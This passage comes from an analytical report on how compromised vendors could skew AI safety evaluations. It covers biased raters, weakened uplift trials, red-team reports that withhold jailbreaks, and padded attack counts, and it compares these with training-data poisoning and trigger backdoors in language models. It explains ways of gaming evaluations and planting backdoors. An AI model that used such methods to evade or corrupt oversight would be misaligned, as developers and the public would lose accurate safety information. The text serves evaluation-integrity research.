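The direction of the disagreements is more revealing than their number. An honest rater will miss some violations and wrongly flag some safe answers. Suppose the rater misses a fifth of the 40 violations and wrongly flags 1% of the 960 safe answers. The rater then reports 32 real violations and about 10 false ones, for a total of about 42, and the model fails as it should. When violations are rare, a few false alarms can offset the misses. The corrupt vendor in the example has 30 misses and no false alarms. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 30 favouring the model would be about one in a billion.

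This argument is limited because honest people disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs, and one called 161 of them harmful while the other called 103 harmful. If the same difference applied to the example, the more lenient person would report about 26 violations instead of 40. The model would still fail a 1% limit but would pass a 3% limit.

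So a one-sided pattern shows that the vendor applied a different standard, but not why. Checking whether the vendor applied that standard consistently can help. Raters who are honestly more tolerant than most people should have been just as tolerant of last year's model. If they became lenient only towards the new model, and only in the week of a launch, the leniency is more suspicious.

### How an uplift trial can miss a dangerous capability

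The developer can at least reread the answers behind safety ratings, but the result of an uplift trial depends on how hard participants worked and what help they had, and much of that leaves no written record.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) is unusually open about who did what in its bioweapons trial. SepalAI and Mercor, which supply expert workers, provided the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their work. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It judged 2.53 too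 close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Such trials were rare at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven developers, lists this one for Anthropic and none for the other six.

Because uplift is a ratio, a small change in the control group's score has a large effect on it. If Deloitte had scored the control group at 22.5% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 result would have reached 2.8. A dishonest vendor would want to score the control group too high, which lowers the uplift. The table shows a made-up trial with ten people in each group, in which the honest result is above the threshold.

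| What goes wrong | Model group | Control group | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| One person in the model group never uses the model | 70% | 25% | 2.8 |
| The grader adds two points to every control plan | 75% | 27% | 2.8 |
| Two control participants are unusually able and score 40% | 75% | 28% | 2.7 |
| One control participant secretly uses the model | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |

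Any one of these would lower the result to an acceptable level. The last is the most damaging and probably the easiest to arrange, since someone only has to ignore what is happening. It also happens without deliberate sabotage. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked chatbots on the control group's laptops and on the laboratory network, but 4 of the 76 control participants still admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

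#### Recruitment and assignment

A vendor can recruit people who are too unskilled for the task, both in the group that uses the model and in the group that doesn't. If almost everyone fails, the trial cannot detect much difference between the groups. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had this problem in an honest trial. They put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with or without language models, and asked them to complete the main steps of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, against five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues note that the low completion rates limited what their tests could detect. They chose beginners because they wanted to know what beginners could do.

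Random assignment prevents anyone from stacking one group with better people, provided nobody can predict it. If participants arrive one at a time and a coordinator knows which group comes next, the coordinator can hold back a strong candidate until a control place opens. Hong and colleagues assigned all 153 people in a single batch, so this could not happen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten of the participants alternated between working with and without models. The alternation is predictable, but each person's ability counts equally in both conditions. The researchers relied on participants' own accounts of their background to decide who was a novice, and a vendor that wanted stronger controls could exploit that.

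#### Effort and working conditions

There is no placebo for a chatbot, so participants always know which group they are in. Those with the model may try less hard, or a supervisor may let them.

The laboratory trial shows how much attendance can matter. 53 of 77 people with models succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 42 of 76 without. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance, and one more success in the model group would have lowered it to about 0.04. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. A vendor that let a few people in the model group skip sessions could have turned a significant result into an insignificant one.

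Participants can also work hard but use the model badly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices several leading models and up to 13 hours on the longest problems. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. A vendor could keep measured uplift low without falsifying any scores by not training participants to use the model.

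The materials given to participants can also affect the results. In the same study, models raised scores on seven of eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a virology problem, the control group scored 58% and the model group 53%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that the model had little to add because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. They also accidentally omitted a required part of the instructions. Poor software can have a similar effect. In the biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model's abilities, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

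#### Grading

A grader who isn't told which group wrote a plan may still be able to infer it from the writing and favour the control group. In the Zhang and Knight study, answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained step-by-step lists far more often, so a grader who wanted to tell the groups apart could have used these differences as clues.

A grader can also change the scoring scheme. Deloitte updated its rubric between two rounds of Anthropic's acquisition trial, and under the new version an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift ratio of 1.53. Revising a rubric is normal and can improve the results. But a rubric that awards more points for material anyone can find online will raise the control group's score and lower the uplift ratio, even if every grader applies it faithfully.

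For the Opus 4 assessment, Deloitte also spent three days red-teaming the models, helped develop the virology tasks, and wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic considered the scores on those questions unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Nothing suggests that Deloitte did any of this dishonestly, and its red-teamers reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the weapons pathway. But when one firm contributes to so many tests, agreement among the tests is weaker evidence than it appears, because a compromised vendor could distort several of them in the same direction.

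Outside companies do report alarming results. Several employees of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of human ratings, co-wrote the Zhang and Knight study, which found that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. But the models, which came from several developers, were already on sale when the study was published, so the finding could not delay a launch.

### How the pass mark affects the damage

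For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used several kinds of pass mark, and they would not be equally easy to cheat.

Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 critical errors across the 12 protocols that participants in the virology trial wrote with the model. If the true average had been 1.8, the limit for a notable result, somebody would have had to add 30 errors in total to produce the reported figure. Anthropic also had the model complete the task five times without a human participant, and these attempts averaged 4.0 errors. Lazy or unsuitable participants could not have affected that figure, although a harsh grader could have.

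The comparison with older models is less reliable. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, while those using its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three, which may explain part of the difference. An honest change in the schedule can make models harder to compare, and a vendor that set the schedule could make such a change deliberately.

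In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have treated even one plan as a sign of notable capability if graders found it credible, greatly improved by the model, and distinguishable from the results of earlier models, but no plan met this standard. To hide such a capability, a vendor would only have to spoil the best plan or make sure that nobody wrote it. If each suitable participant had a 10% chance of producing a plan that met the standard, ten of them would produce at least one about 65% of the time. If five of the ten were unsuitable, the chance would fall to about 41%. Several outside experts graded each plan independently, which makes spoiling a grade harder but doesn't stop a vendor from recruiting unsuitable participants. Anthropic does not name the recruiters or graders for this trial either.

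In the expert red-teaming, 4s from a third of the panel would have suggested the higher capability. A 4, the top grade, means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, while a 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. On a panel of 15, five experts would have to give a 4, so if exactly five did, persuading one of them to give a 3 would bring the result below the threshold. The expert could defend either grade, because the difference between them is a matter of opinion. Since nobody gave Mythos Preview a 4, a vendor would have had to get several experts to lower their grades to hide a result that met the threshold.

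Smaller panels offer less protection. Anthropic also treats a median grade of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model can help with known weapons. The three chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 gave it 3, 3 and 0, a median of 3. If one of the 3s had been a 1, the median would have been 1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but objects that the judgment may depend on fewer than ten experts. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside group to check the chemical and biological assessment before release.

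### Why developers seldom repeat a trial

Repeating a doubtful trial with another vendor is an obvious check, but it takes a lot of time and labor. The laboratory trial scheduled 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory for each of its 153 participants, or almost 24,000 hours in total. It ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. A written exercise takes much less time, but the three human groups in the Mythos Preview virology trial still used up to 448 hours of trained biologists' time. A repeat would also need new participants, because the original ones now know the task.

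Developers also have little time before a launch. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview trials on an earlier snapshot because trials take longer than automated tests, so a second trial would have meant either a delay or an even older snapshot. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Having someone else regrade the saved plans costs much less than a second trial. Regrading may expose a dishonest grader, but it won't reveal a participant who held back or one in the control group who used a chatbot at home.

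## Red-team reports that test too little or leave findings out

A red-teamer who holds back may leave nothing to review, whereas a participant who holds back in an uplift trial leaves a weak plan that someone can reread. If testers report a failure and supply the transcript, the developer knows that the weakness exists, whatever the testers' motives. From a null finding, the developer learns only that these testers, using these methods, did not report a failure. A compromised vendor can therefore produce a reassuring report by searching badly, or by searching well and leaving out what it finds, without controlling any particular share of the evidence.

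### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a fraction *p* of attacks on a model would succeed. The chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that could plausibly have gone unnoticed, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 attempts, the bound is 0.3%. If the vendor made only 200 of those attempts and invented the rest, the bound is actually 1.5%, but the reported number of successes is zero either way.

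The same arithmetic applies to hours worked. If a weakness takes experts seven hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour, a team that works for 21 hours has a 5% chance of missing it. If the vendor bills for 21 hours but its staff work for only seven, the chance rises to 37%. Seven hours is realistic, since Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about breaking models' safeguards, that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months.

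Even if a vendor reports its results honestly, the rule of three understates the risk. It assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the ones real attackers will make. Real attackers read the refusal, change the request and try again, and once somebody finds a method that works, others can copy it. Attackers care about the success rate of the best available method, which may be far higher than the average across a tester's attempts.

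*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) measured this gap on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model for general use in June 2026 with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests and disguised each one in six standard ways, such as encoding the text. Of the 46,956 attempts, 17 succeeded, or 0.04%. Franco then had another language model write attacks, study Fable 5's replies and refine the most promising attacks. This adaptive method succeeded on 393 of the 7,826 requests, or 5.02%. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four agreed.

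The comparison slightly favors the adaptive method, because each adaptive attempt could include many prompts. But even if all 17 fixed successes came from different requests, they would cover only 0.2% of the requests, and the adaptive method succeeded on 23 times as many. A vendor that ran 1,000 of the fixed attacks would have had about a 70% chance of finding nothing. If it found nothing, it could have honestly reported an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, even though an attacker with free software could expect to succeed on one request in 20.

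### Searching in easy places

A vendor that wants a clean result can choose easy prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests that researchers often use to test models. Many of the requests contain words that make a criminal purpose obvious and that few criminals would use. Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite the requests to remove those words while keeping the harmful aim and the details. Averaged over ten models, AdvBench's original requests succeeded 3.86% of the time and the rewritten ones 87.54%. For HarmBench, the success rate was 10.55% before the rewriting and 79.10% after it. It also rose from 3.54% to 88.06% on StrongREJECT, a collection they had not used when designing the method.

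An automated judge decided which answers were both unsafe and practical, so the exact percentages depend on its criteria. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may do better. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and could benefit if free test sets look inadequate. These caveats don't account for a jump of more than 80 points. A vendor that ran AdvBench unchanged would have accurately reported almost no failures in models that failed most of the rewritten requests.

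Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-copies of others. If a model refused all 520, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate at which it complies with such requests. If the near-copies add no information, the bound is about 1%.

A vendor that charges per completed test has a financial reason to test single messages instead of long conversations. Its report would also look much better, because single messages are easier for a model to handle. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 without the standing instructions it gives the model in its own app, 99.34% of the answers to single messages about suicide and self-harm were harmless. In longer conversations with a simulated user, the model responded appropriately throughout only 58% of the time (±14 points). With the app's instructions, that figure was 96%. The two tests use different grading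 standards, so length does not account for the whole difference.

A vendor that tests only known jailbreaks can miss tailored attacks that work. OpenAI used known jailbreaks in one of its own tests of GPT-5, and the reasoning version gave safe answers at least 99.5% of the time in every category. Microsoft's red team, which wrote its own attacks, also found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks, but added that tailored attacks spread over several messages "may occasionally succeed".

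The number of failures a red-team campaign finds also depends on which subjects it tests. In Franco's tests of Fable 5.1, the model's successor, a single persuasive rewording succeeded on 45.6% of requests involving psychological manipulation. All three Claude models that Franco tested resisted more than 94% of attacks concerning privacy or intellectual property. A campaign that concentrated on privacy would find few failures, and the vendor could still title it a general safety review.

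Attack software also becomes outdated. Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, because the older one was no longer the strongest available, and warns that this complicates comparing the two Fable models. A vendor could instead keep using last year's attacking model. Its reports would then show each new model resisting a larger share of attacks, but the attacks would not have improved.

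#### Padding the numbers

A large number of attempts may represent little work. Anthropic runs a public competition with Gray Swan that rewards people for breaking its hacking safeguards. By June 5, 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took on the order of 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. People naturally make small changes and resubmit, and this isn't improper. But 100,000 attempts at that speed cannot be 100,000 separate ideas, so the rule of three would give a misleadingly small bound. A vendor could inflate its total even more easily with a script that sends slight variations of one weak attack.

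A red-team attempt can fail simply because the model is unable to do the task, in which case a refusal prevents no harm. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by choosing hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete. A vendor that chose tasks the model couldn't do could report that no attempt succeeded.

Missing answers cause a similar problem. In Franco's adaptive tests, only 56.1% of attempts on Fable 5 got a response, compared with 91.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Among the prompts each model answered, the success rates were nearly the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The missing answers count in Fable 5's favor if a safeguard blocked those attempts, but not if the tester's connection failed or the developer had suspended the account. A vendor that records every missing answer as a refusal can make a failed test look like a good result, and may do so without noticing.

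### Leaving findings out

A vendor can also test thoroughly and then leave its findings out of the report. This is harder to catch than a false safety rating, because an answer with a false rating is still in the file and someone can regrade it.

In the prompt-injection assessment of GPT-5, two groups' 47 findings were reduced to 10 "notable issues", so the reported results depended heavily on how the findings were sorted. Before release, OpenAI changed its safeguards and the way it handled connectors, and it planned more work on other risks. OpenAI does not explain why the remaining 37 findings were less important. Some were probably duplicates, and others may have been harmless or outside the scope of the test.

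If OpenAI's engineers received all 47 findings and sorted them themselves, they still had a record of any finding they underrated, and a colleague could return to it. If the testers sorted the findings first, OpenAI may have known nothing about the other 37 except their number. A dishonest tester could then have placed a serious weakness among them, or left it out and reported 46 findings, which nobody would have found suspicious. Using two groups of testers gives some protection, since neither can hide a weakness that the other reports. The overlap between their lists also helps a developer estimate how much both missed.

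In a similar case, Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, a company it hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours on the work, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. After a review of the transcripts, Anthropic counted none of them as a complete exploit by Fable 5.1 alone. In one session, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided the job into pieces that looked harmless. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps.

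Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without help from Fable 5.1, though it does not report testing this. Someone could reasonably object that real attackers can use two models too. The system card does not name the reviewers, but it describes the 11 sessions in enough detail for outsiders to debate the point, which they cannot do for the 37 findings on GPT-5.

#### Late, vague or minor

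A compromised vendor may only need to withhold a finding until after the release, when the developer has announced the model, customers have started using it, and withdrawing it would be expensive. Late results can also have innocent causes. Britain's AI Security Institute was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released the model, and it described its results as interim and its testing window as compressed. A compromised vendor could claim a similar reason for a deliberate delay, such as needing another week to reproduce a result.

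A vague write-up can have the same effect as a late one. If red-teamers report only that some long conversations produced unsafe answers, engineers can't tell what to fix. They need the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the number of tries. The number of tries matters because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. A developer who doesn't know how many tries it took may fail to reproduce the problem once or twice and wrongly conclude that it never existed.

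The vendor can also report a weakness promptly and clearly but call it minor. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Reviewers may raise the rating but not lower it, which prevents them from quietly downgrading a finding at the end.

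It does not prevent someone from scoring individual questions too low. If a reviewer decides that a jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops there and the finding is rated only "informational". That judgment depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but today any security scanner can detect it. A vendor could exploit this by claiming, without testing, that older models can do the same thing.

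The question about obtaining the technique has a different weakness. A jailbreak scores 0 on it if a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential. This makes sense when the reporter is honest, but if the reporter is a dishonest employee, the rule lowers the score of a technique they may be planning to sell.

#### What happens to a withheld weakness

Developers can repair only the weaknesses they know about, so a jailbreak that a tester withholds remains in the released model, whereas a false comparison rating misleads the developer once. The jailbreak may become more valuable to the tester on launch day, and the tester could use it or sell it to a criminal or a foreign government. More mundanely, a tester paid by the hour may save a jailbreak for a public bounty that pays for successes. The developer would eventually learn of the weakness, but too late for the release decision.

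Software companies have long had procedures for reporting flaws privately and publishing them once they are fixed. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers how to adapt these procedures to AI safeguards. They help honest researchers reach the right people, but do little about a vendor that never admits to having found anything.

### Invented and exaggerated failures

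Red-teamers can also report failures that did not happen, or make small ones sound serious. A bounty gives them a reason to exaggerate because it rewards success, while hourly pay gives them a reason to pad their hours. Anthropic has used both. It ran a private competition to break Fable 5, but participants found the task so difficult that Anthropic decided to continue the work at an hourly rate, partly to keep them engaged.

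Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that after one researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them. The company said the rest contained only general information that was already public. A tester could honestly mistake another model's output for Fable 5's, because when Fable 5's safeguards block a request in Anthropic's app, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it. The app tells the user about the switch, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

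Lenient grading can produce many false failures. Franco's attack software scored answers during the attack, and the panel of five models then checked the apparent successes. With one method used on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of these, or 7.7% of all 4,346 attempts, which means the software had flagged roughly 2,150 attempts, about half. A vendor could skip the panel's check and report the higher figure to frighten a customer into buying more tests, or reassure the customer by choosing a judge that classifies fewer answers as harmful. Four of the five panel models each classified between 58% and 67% of the disputed answers as harmful, while the fifth classified only 20% as harmful.

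An argument over severity caused the largest disruption so far. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on July 1.

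Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the report from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them. Moussouris, a security specialist quoted by Willison (2026), gave a similar account, in which Fable 5 refused to review flawed code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work on other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration.

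Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play the report down, but others can repeat its comparison because the Amazon researchers had supplied something specific to test. An invented or inflated failure does harm while it is disputed, until somebody reruns the attack and settles the dispute. To expose a false null finding, the developer has to conduct the missing search itself.

### Two null findings that others could test

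Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate AI systems that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. Before using them widely, the company offered a bounty for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype, and none of them found such a method. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

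The earlier null finding was probably correct for the prototype, which also refused many harmless questions. Anthropic had made the newer version less restrictive, and different people attacked it. Either change could explain the attackers' successes. A developer that relied only on the bounty would have had evidence from 3,000 hours of honest testing, but on a system it no longer used.

Anthropic made narrower claims about Fable 5's hacking safeguards. It wrote that breaking them was extremely difficult but possible. It also published results from several groups, and those results varied a good deal.

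| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method, about five more on another | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
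| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking requests, then some multi-step attacks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

None of them found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the private competition alone would put the success rate below 0.15%, yet the AI Security Institute got harmful answers within hours. The two results are compatible because competition participants had to complete a whole hacking task, while the institute's first success needed only an answer to a single request. But anyone who saw only the competition result would have thought the safeguards were stronger than they were.

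Anthropic lists several limits on the competition. Participants could not connect their own software to the model, so they could not automate their attacks on a large scale. They also could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7.

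Later testing supported the narrow claim but not a broader one. Franco found 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, but its failure rate was close to zero on exploit development and ransomware, which Anthropic had designed the hacking safeguards to block. Its weakest subject was misinformation. Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 already known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall's company, 0DIN, collects jailbreaks and has an interest in showing that they matter. But it also counted 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, so its results, like Anthropic's, show improvement. The unnamed partner's 30 failures and Hall's 11 successes may reflect different jailbreaks or different subjects.

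According to Anthropic, nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. A critical jailbreak must be universal, easy to discover, and easy to turn into an attack, so the September statement may not cover a universal jailbreak that took an expert months to find.

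These testers were presumably all honest, yet their results ranged from no successes to a working exploit, so a false null finding from a compromised vendor would have fallen within the normal range. 10a Labs, for instance, spent about 20 hours trying established methods on a ransomware task without success. There is no reason to doubt that work, but a vendor that worked for two hours and billed for 20 could have sent Anthropic the same conclusion.

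### What red-teaming is still good for

Unlike fixed tests, red-teaming gives developers an idea of how much work a determined person would need to do to break a model. Computer Weekly's account of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden that improvement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts still found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

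Reported failures are useful even when the developer does not trust the people reporting them. Anthropic disagreed with the government about the Amazon report, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. OpenAI fixed some of GPT-5's weaknesses before release. These benefits come from the failures that testers disclose, and a vendor that reports a few genuine findings may be hard to suspect of withholding another.

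A red team can easily falsify the time it needed to break a model. A team that finds a jailbreak in two hours can work on something else for the rest of the week and report that the jailbreak took 40 hours. The developer could reproduce the jailbreak from the transcript but would still overestimate the strength of its safeguards.

The more basic criticism is that red-teaming can be performative, done mainly so that a developer can say it did it. The Fable 5 campaign gives this some support. Anthropic chose most of the tasks, and most of the contracted testers attacked a substitute model. Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The AI Security Institute got answers to individual hacking requests in a few hours and had partial success with longer tasks after about two more days. Anthropic released the model while that testing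 continued.

In its defence, Anthropic had never promised that nobody would break the safeguards. It was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, and the institute had not found one. The company also published the unfavourable results and the limits of the favourable ones, which a purely performative exercise would probably have left out. But Anthropic did not define what withstanding an attack meant, so both sides can claim the evidence supports them. It also did not say which result would have delayed the release. If no result would delay a release, a vendor has little reason to search hard, and a dishonest vendor gains little by hiding what it finds, except the chance to use or sell it.

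## How corrupted evaluations differ from poisoned training data

Someone who poisons training data creates a weakness in the model by inserting corrupted examples so that it learns something unwanted. A corrupted evaluation leaves the model unchanged but alters what the developer believes about it. For example, a vendor that hides a jailbreak conceals a weakness the model already had, and the developer loses the chance to fix it that an honest report would have given.

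A vendor that hides a model's flaws can work only with those the model already has, but someone who poisons training data can choose which flaw to add. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers about explosives 4% of the time. If a vendor marks those answers as safe, the rate stays at 4%, and the answers harm people only if the developer releases the model. A poisoner could start with a model that never gives such answers and teach it to give them whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

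| | Poisoned training data | Corrupted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | How to get examples into the data, and which examples will teach the flaw | Which result would look good, and roughly where the pass mark lies |
| When it can act | Before or during training, possibly long before release | Between the first test version and the release decision |
| How many records it needs | Often hundreds, among millions | Sometimes one, among ten or a thousand |
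| Whether it works | Uncertain, because later training may weaken the flaw | The score certainly changes, but harm requires an existing flaw |
| What trace it leaves | Bad examples in the data and a changed model | Labels that do not fit the answers, or nothing if testers never searched |
| How the developer finds it | By searching the data or the model for an unknown trigger | By having someone else repeat the test or reread the answers |
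| How the developer repairs it | By retraining, or by further training that may not work | By repeating the test, then fixing whatever it reveals |

### How many records an attacker needs

Earlier experiments assumed that a poisoner would control a percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each made of ordinary text, a trigger and gibberish.

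With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical this would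 be.

The distortion in comparison ratings depends on the share of ratings the attacker controls. If 250 ratings out of 1,000 always favour the new model, they turn a tie into a win rate of 62.5%. If the developer collects 100,000 ratings, the same 250 raise the win rate only to 50.1%. A developer can therefore dilute a fixed number of false ratings with honest ones, which does not seem to work against a fixed number of poisoned documents. Dilution fails if all the extra ratings come from the same compromised vendor.

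Evaluations are small enough for a single record to matter. Changing one label in a thousand moves a violation rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and changing one grade on a panel of three experts can change the median. By contrast, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words), of which an average poisoned document made up about 1,680, and even 100 such documents failed to produce a working backdoor.

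The figure of 250 therefore has no special meaning for evaluations, and it may not carry over to other kinds of poisoning. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

In preference data, the comparisons that developers use in training, the share of false comparisons seems to matter more than their number. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes an earlier theoretical result that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. In this respect, poisoned preferences are more like a tilted win rate than like poisoned web pages.

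### Why poison has to survive training

An older experiment gives an idea of how much harder it is to corrupt a chatbot than the model that judges its answers. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the chatbot using the reward model's scores for its answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious rater who added a trigger to harmful prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the better one.

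Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from about 73% to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy stayed normal otherwise. But the backdoor reached the finished chatbot only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were false. A rate of 3% was enough if the chatbot trained for twice as long, or if the rater concentrated on a single topic, murder.

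The two thresholds do not measure quite the same thing, and the experiment used Llama 2 models, which are now very old. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts for both stages. Still, the reward model is itself a kind of evaluator, and corrupting it took about a tenth of the false labels needed to corrupt the model it trained. In a human evaluation, no model has to learn from the ratings, so each false rating counts in full toward the total.

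Poison in the first stage of training, when a model reads huge amounts of text, has to survive more training before it can affect the finished model. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not put their models through the later stages that a commercial model undergoes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) included those stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three small models on text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into assistants that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant run a command chosen by the attacker.

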